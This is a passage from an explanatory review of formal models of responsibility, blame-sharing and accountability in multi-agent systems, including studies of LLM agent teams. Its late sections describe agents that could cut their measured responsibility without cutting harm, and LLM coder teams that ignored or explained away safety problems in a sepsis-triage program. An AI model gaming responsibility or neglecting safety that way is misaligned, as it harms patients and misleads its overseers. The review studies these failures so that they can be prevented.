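Yazdanpanah and colleagues apply this to the four leaders whose pills killed the king, where the responsible coalitions were NS, ES, WS and NEW. If S enters first, there is nobody to pair with. If S enters second or third, S completes a pair. If S enters last, N, E and W already form a responsible coalition. S therefore makes the difference in half of all orders and gets a share of 1/2. The other three are interchangeable in the list of coalitions, so each gets 1/6.

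Yazdanpanah and colleagues describe this as giving more responsibility to agents with more power. However, the shares are not proportional to the weight of the pills. N's pill weighs 1 gram and E's and W's pills weigh 3 grams, but all three leaders get the same share.

The degree of responsibility 1/(k+1) cannot distinguish the leaders. Baier and colleagues translate it as 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible coalition to which the agent belongs. For each leader, that coalition is a pair, so all four get 1/2, although S belongs to three pairs and the others to one each. In their three-player example, every player had a degree of 1/2 although player 3 was indispensable, whereas the Shapley value gives 2/3 to player 3 and 1/6 to each of the others.

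Baier and colleagues warn that Shapley shares are suitable for comparing agents within one situation, but not for comparing different situations. The degree does not have this drawback. Each winning voter in the 6–5 vote has a degree of 1 but, with the other votes fixed, a Shapley share of only 1/6, because six people were equally decisive. In the 11–0 vote, each voter's share is 1/11.

### Why this formula and not another

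The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the value of the coalition of all agents.
- **Symmetry.** Two agents who add the same value to every coalition get the same share.
- **Dummy player.** An agent who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If one adds the coalition values of two games together, each agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two games.

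Friedenberg and Halpern keep efficiency and symmetry but replace the other two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, if an agent adds at least as much to every coalition in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that these three axioms are enough to determine the Shapley value.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues misapply additivity when they infer that an agent's share for "a murder or a robbery" is the sum of its shares for each crime. The agents' shares add up to 1 for the murder and 1 for the robbery, so the sums would add up to 2, but the shares for the combined outcome cannot add up to more than 1.

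Efficiency is the most controversial axiom, because it assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss a 1968 argument by the philosopher Cooper, who compared group responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from the combination, so no ingredient accounts for a particular fraction of it. The law also sometimes lets a victim recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, which suggests that each is fully responsible. Friedenberg and Halpern reply that considerations other than blame affect who must pay, and that shares still matter when the person who paid tries to recover money from the others.

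This reply is convincing for money but less so for guilt, because a murderer does not become half as guilty by finding an accomplice. It seems best to treat Shapley shares as a way of dividing a cost, which is also how Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using them. If the king's death carried a fine of 1,200 coins, S would pay 600 and the others 200 each. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied the Shapley value to damages caused by a sequence of people and found that it agreed well with some earlier court decisions.

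### Four bystanders

The shares depend on the test for responsibility that one starts with. For the road accident with three victims and four bystanders, where the outcome is that at least one victim dies, Baier and colleagues calculate the shares before the event and for several courses of events:

| What happened | Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | forward responsibility | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
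| 1 and 3 helped | guaranteed prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only 1 helped, and the others would never have helped | prevention with others fixed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| only 1 helped, but 4 would have helped if 3 had | prevention with others fixed | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The last two rows describe the same visible events. In the third row, any two of bystanders 2, 3 and 4 could have saved the remaining victims, so the three have equal shares. In the fourth row, bystander 3 could have saved everyone by acting first, because bystander 4 would have followed. Bystanders 2 and 4 could have saved everyone only as a pair. Bystander 3's share is therefore double what it was in the third row, though bystander 3 may not have known that bystander 4 would follow.

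The second row does not match the paper's definition. After bystander 1 had helped, bystanders 2 and 3 could together have guaranteed that the other two victims survived, whatever bystander 4 did, so they are a responsible coalition, as is bystander 4 alone. The correct shares are 2/3 for bystander 4 and 1/6 each for bystanders 2 and 3.

These shares are hard to defend because guaranteed prevention does not account for the help bystander 3 gave. If we instead hold the others' choices fixed and assume that nobody's choice depended on anyone else's, bystanders 2 and 4 could each have saved the last victim, so each gets a share of 1/2.

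### The blame of a group

The definitions so far treat a coalition as either responsible or not. Friedenberg and Halpern allow degrees of responsibility, because coordination can be more or less difficult. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish and therefore does so too. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for individual blame, each fisherman's degree of blame is close to 0, because one person's restraint would hardly have changed the probability of the outcome. It would also be odd to fault the fishermen for their beliefs, which turned out to be correct.

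Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to groups. They compare the actual situation with alternatives that the group could have brought about by coordinating, for example by installing sensors or fining those who overfish. For each alternative, they calculate how much it would have reduced the probability of the outcome and discount that reduction for the extra cost. The group's blame is the highest result. If no two fishermen share a language, coordination is very costly and the group has little blame. The blame depends on whether the fishermen could have coordinated, not on whether they would have wanted to. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the whole group's blame among its members.

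They illustrate this with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Members 1 to 5 vote no, and the bill fails. Member 1 thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes. Member 1 also thought that a coalition could put pressure on the committee at a cost of 100 per coalition member, and that this would raise everyone's chance by 5 percentage points per coalition member. Changing member 1's own vote would have cost another 2,000. The other members' beliefs and votes differ from this in one respect each:

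| Member | Difference from member 1 | Blame of the whole group | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| 2 | changing own vote costs only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| 3 | pressure adds only 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| 4 | pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| 5 | others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| 6 | voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

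Member 2 has more blame than member 1 because voting yes would have been a smaller sacrifice. Member 3 believes pressure is less effective. This belief reduces the group's blame but slightly raises member 3's own, because a single vote matters more when the group has few other ways to pass the bill. Member 6 voted yes but still has a little blame for not pressuring the others.

Each row uses a different member's beliefs, so the sum of the last column has no meaning. A court dividing damages would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for everyone. Friedenberg and Halpern do not specify which to use.

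### Agents that make many decisions

Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams whose members make decisions repeatedly. They divide the team's inefficiency among its members. Inefficiency is the difference between the best expected result the team could have achieved and the expected result of the strategies it used. A coalition's value is the improvement it could have achieved by changing its strategies while the other members kept theirs.

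One proposed requirement is that blame should encourage good performance. If an agent switches to a strategy that improves the team's result while the others' strategies stay fixed, its blame should not increase. The Shapley value can violate this requirement. Suppose two robots could deliver 10 packages by working together, but the second stays idle. The first can either wait for help and deliver nothing or work alone and deliver 2, after which the second can add nothing. Under the Shapley value, the first robot gets more blame for working alone than for waiting, even though the team delivers more.

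If the first robot waits, the team falls short by 10 packages, and the Shapley value assigns 1 to the first robot and 9 to the second. If the first robot works alone, the team falls short by 8, and each robot is assigned 4. The first robot's blame rises from 1 to 4 because it did useful work, and a designer would not want to teach it to wait. One could defend this result on the grounds that working alone also made it impossible for the second robot to help, but the second robot was not going to help anyway.

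Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and the rule that agents who add nothing get no blame. They propose a compromise called average participation. It divides each coalition's possible improvement equally among the members who could make a difference in at least one coalition, then averages the results over all coalitions. In the example, the first robot's blame falls from 2.33 to 1.33 when it works alone.

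The cost is that much of the inefficiency goes unassigned. In one of the paper's tests, four agents all make the wrong choice, and a certain number of them would have to change it to fix the problem. The formulas imply these totals, where 1 means that the method assigns exactly the whole inefficiency:

| Agents who must change | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
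|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

The Banzhaf index works like the Shapley value but gives every coalition of the other agents equal weight. Under marginal contribution, each agent's blame equals the improvement it could have made alone. With four agents, the total blame is four times the inefficiency if any one of them could have fixed the problem alone, and zero if two had to change. Under average participation, the total never exceeds the inefficiency, but it is close to zero when all four agents had to change, even though a team most needs to know what went wrong in that case.

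An investigator may also be unsure which strategies the agents were following. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame, following the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence ensures this, but the total blame then falls as the evidence gets weaker.

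### Which decisions were the mistakes

An investigator may want to identify the decisions that caused a failure rather than assess whole strategies. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that the standard definitions of cause often pick out the wrong decisions because they ignore what agents knew when they acted.

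In Triantafyllou and colleagues' first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin poisons it at the first, and would have done so at the second if the water had still been clean. To save the victim, we have to change both decisions, so the but-for test counts the second decision, not to add poison, as part of the cause of death. But the assassin left the water alone only because it already contained poison. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore count an agent's decision as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative scenario. Otherwise, they treat the changed decision as one of the circumstances of that scenario.

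Their other example concerns Halpern's 2015 definition. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If we hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues exclude the bodyguard's choice by requiring that the cause and the changed circumstances be minimal together. Changing the assassin's act alone would have saved the victim, so a combination that also includes the bodyguard's choice is not minimal.

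They also found that agents can reduce their degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's formula. An assassin who poisons the water once and would not have tried again has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of only 1/2, because saving the victim requires two changes. Their proposed correction does not count changes to the agent's own later decisions, so both assassins get 1. It also considers all the causes an agent took part in, instead of only the most favourable one.

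To find out how much these differences matter, the researchers simulated a version of the card game Goofspiel with two teams of two. In each round, the players see a prize card and each play a card from their hand, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. They analysed 250 games of 4 to 8 rounds each that one of the teams had failed to win.

The team made 12 decisions in each six-round game. In at least half of these games, Halpern's definition counted 2 or more of them as parts of causes when the players would have had different information, and the but-for test did so for 3 or more. Correcting violations of the two requirements changed the two players' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculation, and a typical change would be smaller. The experiment shows that the choice of definition can greatly affect the result, but it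 assumes that the two requirements are right, and someone who accepts Halpern's definition would not regard the changes as corrections.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

Mu and Najib divide responsibility in games where the same actions can have different results. A coalition's value is the probability of the outcome if its members keep to their strategies and everyone else does whatever makes the outcome least likely.

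In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If the cars had braked, the first would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. The probability of a crash if both had braked is therefore 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. That risk was unavoidable, which leaves 0.88 to divide between the cars.

When both cars are braking, the risk is 0.12. If only the first car stops braking, the risk rises to 0.6. If the second car has already stopped braking, the risk rises from 0.2 to 1 when the first car stops braking too. The first car's share is the average of these two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car a share of 0.24.

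The first car gets the larger share of responsibility because braking would have been more likely to work. This makes sense if the difference is due to the road. But if the second car slides because its owner never replaced the tyres, that neglect reduces the second car's share. To avoid this, the model would have to include the decision not to replace the tyres.

Mu and Najib prove three fairness properties. The shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, agents who make equal contributions get equal shares, and agents who contribute nothing get nothing. They also state three consistency properties:

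- An agent's share for "X or Y" is at most the sum of its shares for X and for Y.
- It equals that sum if X and Y cannot both happen and are avoidable.
- It does not fall when one widens an outcome to a more inclusive one that is still avoidable.

All three are false. Suppose a manager can keep a robot in the garage or send it down a narrow lane, where it has to scrape either a car or a van. The manager sends it out and it scrapes the car. For the damage to the car, the manager and the robot each get 1/2. For damage to the van, which did not occur, both get 0. But for the outcome "the car or the van is damaged", the manager gets 1 and the robot gets 0. The manager's share for this wider outcome is more than the sum of its shares for the car and the van, while the robot's share is lower than its share for the car alone.

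The mistakes are in the proofs, one of which relies on a reversed inequality. The measure itself gives reasonable answers here. The manager's decision made some damage certain, but both decisions were needed for the car to be damaged.

### How people divide responsibility

Psychologists have compared such formulas with ordinary judgements of responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan, 2013) distinguishes two influences on these judgements. Pivotality, which Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility measures, is how close an agent came to making a difference to the actual outcome. Criticality is how important the agent seemed for the outcome before anyone acted.

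An agent's pivotality can be high even if the agent didn't seem essential beforehand, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose all four members of a team fail at their tasks and the team loses. If one success would have been enough to win, each member could have changed the result alone, so each has a pivotality of 1. But no member seemed essential beforehand, because any of the other three might have succeeded. If the team needed four successes, each member was essential, but each has a pivotality of only 1/4 because the other three failed too.

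Lagnado and colleagues varied pivotality and criticality in an experiment and asked people to judge how responsible the team members were. The results supported a model in which both matter, which could also explain earlier findings. Chockler and Halpern's formula therefore captures part of how people judge responsibility but leaves out how important an agent seemed in advance. The Shapley value fits this pattern less well. It gives every member 1/4 in both versions of the example, because the four members are always interchangeable and their shares must add up to 1.

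Agreement with ordinary judgements is not a decisive test of a formula. People may have good reasons to blame someone whose role was critical, such as wanting essential team members to take more care, but a court dividing damages may have other aims.

### When nobody is responsible

Every method of dividing responsibility needs at least one responsible coalition to start from. Requiring that an individual be responsible is more demanding and can leave a responsibility gap. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov describe two factories that each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant and decide simultaneously whether to dump it into a river, where 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Neither factory can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other might dump its waste. So if the fish die, neither factory is responsible under guaranteed prevention.

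This holds even if only one factory dumps its waste. That factory killed the fish by itself, yet it is not responsible because the other factory could have dumped its waste too. Prevention with others fixed avoids this absurd result but still leaves a gap if both factories pollute. Braham and van Hees's condition leaves no gap, but it makes a factory responsible for deaths it could not have prevented.

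Another remedy is to make the agents decide in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier decisions. If factory A decides first and does not pollute, factory B can guarantee that the fish survive, so B is responsible if it then pollutes. Jiang and Naumov compare this to traffic rules about who must give way. But if A pollutes, nobody is responsible, whatever B does. A fixed order also does not help with Barry Beach's petition for clemency, because a refusal by whichever official acts first decides the outcome. Deciding in turn also takes time and requires that the agents can observe each other.

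### Holding the group responsible

One can also assign responsibility to the smallest coalition that could have prevented the outcome, rather than to an individual. Suppose three factories have 20 kilograms of pollutant each and decide in the order A, B, C. A does not pollute, but B and C do, and the fish die. Neither B nor C alone could have guaranteed that the fish survived, but together they could have, so they are responsible as a pair. Jiang and Naumov object that this can lead to a "circle of blame", in which the members blame each other.

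The Shapley value would break the circle by giving B and C half the responsibility each. Baier and colleagues show that, under their method, every agent's share is zero only if the outcome was impossible or all the agents together could not have guaranteed avoiding it. Dividing group responsibility therefore closes almost every responsibility gap, but it can do so by assigning responsibility to innocent agents. If two factories, A and B, decide simultaneously and only A pollutes, the smallest coalition that could have guaranteed the fish's survival is still A and B together, so B gets half the responsibility for deaths it did nothing to cause.

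### Responsibility for the gap

Jiang and Naumov prefer higher-order responsibility, an idea from Shi's work. An agent has second-order responsibility if the outcome occurs, nobody is responsible for it in the ordinary sense, and the agent could have guaranteed that this combination would not arise. When factories A and B decide in turn whether to pollute, A has second-order responsibility if it pollutes, because not polluting would have ensured that either the fish survived or B was responsible for killing them.

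For example, if a conference never assigned a reviewer to a paper, no reviewer is responsible for the missing review. The programme chair, who should have assigned one, has second-order responsibility. Similarly, if the clemency board acts first and refuses to support Beach, it has second-order responsibility for his imprisonment. If it had supported him, the Governor would have been responsible for any refusal.

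With three factories, there can be a second-order gap too, which third-order responsibility closes:

| Who pollutes | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| only C | C | first |
| B, and perhaps C, but not A | B | second |
| A, and perhaps others | A | third |

Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents act once each, in a fixed order, and the outcome is avoidable, some agent is always responsible at order n or lower. Shi had proved a similar result for more general games in which an agent can act repeatedly. Applied to agents with two options each, Shi's result guarantees only that some agent is responsible at order 2ⁿ − 1 or lower. For ten agents, Jiang and Naumov's result lowers the limit from 1,023 to 10.

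The table also shows a drawback of this remedy. Only the first factory to pollute is ever responsible. Once A has dumped its waste, B and C can dump theirs without being responsible at any order, even though they do exactly what A did. Second-order responsibility is also responsibility for leaving nobody to answer for the deaths, rather than for the deaths themselves, and it is not obvious that it deserves the same penalty.

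The remedy also depends on the agents acting in turn. If the two factories decide simultaneously, A cannot avoid the gap by holding back, because B may pollute and still not be responsible. Neither factory then has responsibility of the second order or higher.

### When several agents are responsible

Diffusion is the opposite of a responsibility gap and occurs when several agents are individually responsible for the same outcome. If the two factories have only 10 kilograms of pollutant each, the fish die only if both pollute, and each is then responsible because it could have prevented the deaths. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* treats diffusion as a defect because each agent may wait for the others to act and then blame them.

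Closing a gap can create diffusion. In the paper's example, Ann, Bob and Charles are a salsa team, and the rules require a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose without consulting each other, end up in three different colours and are disqualified. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a gap. The order in which they choose makes a difference:

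| Order | Responsible if the team is disqualified |
|---|---|
| all at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, who could each have matched Ann |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann, who could have matched either of them |

Letting Ann choose last avoids both problems. But if two agents could each have prevented the outcome without seeing the other's choice, they keep that power in any order, so changing the order cannot remove the diffusion of responsibility.

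Finding a suitable order can also be difficult. To confirm that there is no gap, one has to check that for every harmful combination of actions, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented the harm whatever response followed. If a compact formula describes the situation, this problem is complete for the class Π₃, which lies above NP. Ruling out diffusion is complete for the lower class Π₂. Surprisingly, ruling out both gaps and diffusion is also complete for Π₂. Checking for gaps gets harder as the order of responsibility increases, and for order d the problem is complete for Π₂ₔ₊₁.

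A procedure without gaps or diffusion can still hold the wrong person responsible. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry could not have stopped in time, so in their model only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on. The model always has exactly one responsible person, but here it is the uncle, who was trying to obey the law. The model leaves out the lorry driver's earlier decision to follow so closely.

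Eliminating responsibility gaps can also concentrate power. Jiang and Naumov report an earlier theorem by Naumov and Tao about procedures in which all agents act at once at each step and have perfect information. Such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every course of events includes a step at which one agent can guarantee either result. A committee using such a procedure must therefore let one member decide alone at some point if it wants somebody to be responsible for every decision.

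Eliminating diffusion can make a system less safe. In the car with the failed detector, both the driver and the assistant are responsible under guaranteed prevention. A designer could make the driver the only responsible agent by removing the assistant's ability to brake. This would make it easier to say who was at fault, but the car would crash whenever the driver failed to brake for an obstacle.

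## Responsibility in AI accountability

The formal definitions of responsibility only identify the responsible agents and may give each a share of the responsibility. Accountability also requires someone the agents must answer to, an explanation that this person can demand, and consequences. For example, if the driver is the only agent responsible for a crash, that settles who was at fault, but not who may question the driver or what happens next.

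### Answering for what one did

Cranefield and Oren found little agreement about accountability in other fields. One review they cite counted 113 conceptions of it in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations. But there is a common core, in which accountability concerns an agent's past performance of a task for others and has three phases. First, the agent gives information about what it did. The other party then questions this account, and the agent defends it. Finally, the other party reaches a judgement and decides on the consequences, which may include a sanction, compensation, putting the failure right, or changing the rules to prevent a recurrence.

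Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with an imaginary earthquake. A robot carrying supplies gives way to a rescue robot, takes a longer route and meets a hazard that is not on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the wounded get much worse. The human operator asks the robot why it did not request a special mapping flight. It replies that its rules allow such a flight only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour, sends a large drone with the urgent supplies and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator had not consulted a maintenance technician.

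The supply robot contributed to the delay. Requesting a flight might have prevented the delay, but the robot's rules excluded that alternative. The robot would therefore not be responsible under a definition limited to acceptable alternatives. The inquiry was still useful because it got the supplies delivered and exposed a bad rule. The operator, who had asked the questions the first time, had to answer for the drones.

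An inquiry also has drawbacks, so not every imperfect result justifies one. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes, the passenger has no complaint when it takes 25, even if 20 was possible. The measures of blame that divide up a team's shortfall from its best achievable result would instead blame the driver for the extra five minutes. If the trip takes 31 minutes, the passenger may have grounds to complain but may not bother unless the delay made them miss a flight. Cranefield and Oren also warn that inquiries tend to produce new rules, which can accumulate into bureaucracy.

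The formal work can help with the questioning. In *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) imagine an accuser who names a strategy that would have avoided the outcome, given what everyone else did. As with strong passive responsibility, the accused agent has an excuse unless the named strategy dominates its own.

An agent's goals may also conflict. Suppose a robot could have delivered either food or medicine, but not both, and delivered neither. An accuser can point out that it could have delivered either one. Parker and colleagues hold that the robot is not responsible for failing to deliver both, because no strategy would have achieved that.

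### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Developers face a practical version of the information phase when a team of language-model agents fails a task. They have a record of the run, which may contain dozens of steps, and want to know which agent made the decisive mistake and when. Researchers have tried to automate this by having another language model read the record and identify the agent and step. A common test is Who&When, a 2025 benchmark with 184 failed runs.

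*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., October 2026) reported how often recent models found the right answer on this benchmark. The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
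| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The agent is easier to find than the step, partly because one agent may act many times. The differences between models on the long runs mean little. All of those percentages are multiples of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 long runs, so a single run would change a score by almost 4 points.

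Even so, models have probably improved. *AgenTracer* reported that leading reasoning models traced failures with accuracy generally below 10%. The paper's own model, much smaller and trained specifically for this task, beat large commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the failing step from the internal activations of small open models. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, compared with 11% to 14% for three ways of asking the model directly. They conclude that models contain more information about failures than appears in their answers. But they trained the classifier on labelled failures, so part of its advantage may come from learning which kinds of step the annotators tend to mark.

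Another limit is the record itself. Who&When shows what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that at least 21% of its cases cannot be reliably traced from such a record. They built their own benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete records, and tested how much the missing information matters:

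| What the investigating model had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| complete record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| complete record and the ability to re-run the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

These figures assume that the investigating model also had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the complete record fell to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. Better records greatly improve accuracy, but the model still picks the wrong step most of the time.

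### Which step was the mistake?

An accuracy figure also depends on which answer the benchmark treats as correct. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that fails to catch it. They attribute the failure to the verifier, because the team could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest step whose error led to it, which in this case is the step where the agent invented the fact.

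The agent that invented a fact and the verifier that should have caught it both contributed to the failure, and either could have prevented it even if the other had acted the same way. TraceElephant picks the verifier because the verifier had a duty to check, so its correct answer depends partly on a norm. That answer may suit a developer who wants to improve the checks, but someone who wants fewer invented facts would rather find the agent that invented this one.

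*Who&When Pro* avoids this choice by inserting an error into successful runs to create its 12,326 failed ones. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the researchers kept a run only if the error turned success into failure. The marked step is therefore a but-for cause, assuming the rest of the run would otherwise have gone as before. But a later agent may have been able to catch the error, and the label leaves that agent out.

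Human experts do not always agree on which steps caused a multi-agent system to fail. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The experts sometimes disagreed about how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts writing code straight away.

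The paper therefore proposes ranking steps by how many experts marked them and comparing that ranking with one that a model produces over several attempts. On the long runs, the best model scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The paper argues that models seemed bad at tracing failures only because earlier benchmarks accepted a single answer.

Experts can agree much better when they have to choose one critical error, so that conclusion is too strong. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators did this for 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.91 on tasks from a benchmark of customer-service agents that have to follow a written policy, and 0.67 on much longer programming tasks. Agreement on the customer-service tasks may have been so high because a policy specifies in advance what an agent should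 do.

### Planning with responsibility in mind

Agents can also take responsibility into account before they act. In *Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu, Najib and Oren (2025) look for a Nash equilibrium among agents that each seek to balance reward and responsibility. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy.

They define passive responsibility as prevention with others fixed. In a game with one round, its degree is

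(probability that the others act as they did and the outcome does not occur) / (probability that the outcome does not occur)

In their example, two agents can each try to catch a ball or skip it, and they collide if both try to catch it. Agent 1 gets a reward of 2 for trying and 1 for skipping. Suppose agent 2 tries half the time. If both try and collide, agent 1's degree of responsibility depends on how often it usually skips:

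| How often agent 1 skips | Chance of a collision | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 1's degree of responsibility for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| 10% | 45% | 1.9 | 1/11 |
| never | 50% | 2 | 0 |

Agent 1 can therefore reduce its degree of responsibility and earn more by making collisions more likely. If it never skips, it is still passively responsible for a collision because it could have skipped, but its degree of responsibility is zero. The formula measures how often the agent skips, when it should measure whether the agent could have skipped. Mu and colleagues' calculation for this example mistakenly includes the chance of a collision in the denominator instead of the chance that only agent 2 skips, but their result also falls to zero for agents that never skip.

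Whether agents would exploit this depends on how their designer combines responsibility with reward. An agent that simply preferred a lower degree of responsibility would have no reason not to exploit it.

An agent can lower its responsibility in other ways without lowering the harm. If an agent is responsible only when it could have prevented the outcome with the others held fixed, it can escape responsibility by making sure that someone else would cause the harm anyway. It could also hand the harmful step to another agent. It would be safer to penalise agents for the harm itself and use responsibility only to divide a cost.

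Parker and colleagues' approach gives better incentives because it considers everything the other agents might do. They prove that an agent minimises both forms of responsibility they define if and only if no other strategy dominates its strategy and its strategy minimises regret. Regret is the gap between the result and the best the agent could have achieved given what the others did.

Suppose two factories can each kill the fish in a river by polluting it, and each cares first about the fish and then about saving money. If a factory pollutes, its worst regret is having killed fish that would have lived. If it doesn't pollute, its worst regret is having spent money trying to save fish that the other factory killed anyway. Minimising regret therefore favours not polluting. But if a factory is certain that the other will pollute, it has nothing to regret about polluting too.

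### When a team neglects safety

Agents can also fail to prevent harm without trying to avoid responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same language model. In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal.

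The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of them, which would push the average cost above $1,000. By Parker and colleagues' rule, no agent is responsible for failing to meet both goals. The experiment does show which goal the agents gave up.

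In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. With most models, the teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap in the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a similar task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team did on another task.

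Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the complete program. When they found a safety problem, they were more likely to leave it alone, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that freely changes other agents' work can do damage, but here it meant that no agent took care of the whole program.

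The most reliable remedy the researchers tried was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. Appointing a safety lead without the document worked well for three of the five models. Giving all the agents a group chat helped only partly, and only with some models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

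To see how much diffusion of responsibility explains, they compared runs that were alike in whether any agent tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, in percentage points, with and without this adjustment:

| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage after adjusting for testing, finding harm and trying to fix it |
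|---|---|---|
| single agent | 24 | 4 |
| team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| team with both | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the advantage from a safety lead. They explain almost none of the document's effect. The researchers think the document simply made the agents more cautious.

The 84% may be too high because the language model that labelled the behaviours already knew how many sepsis cases the program had missed. This could have affected what it looked for, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models were from Anthropic's Claude family. The benefit of a safety lead is more certain, because the researchers measured it by comparing teams they had set up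 differently. It also appeared in tests where one of the models wrote consulting proposals and an independent ethics lead supervised the team.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao define diffusion differently, as several agents each having been able to prevent the outcome. Srinivasan's ordinary teams probably had that kind too, since the coders shared a workspace and had tools for editing files, so each could probably have repaired the finished program. Appointing a lead improves the behaviour but does not take this power away from the others, so diffusion in Naumov and Tao's sense remains.

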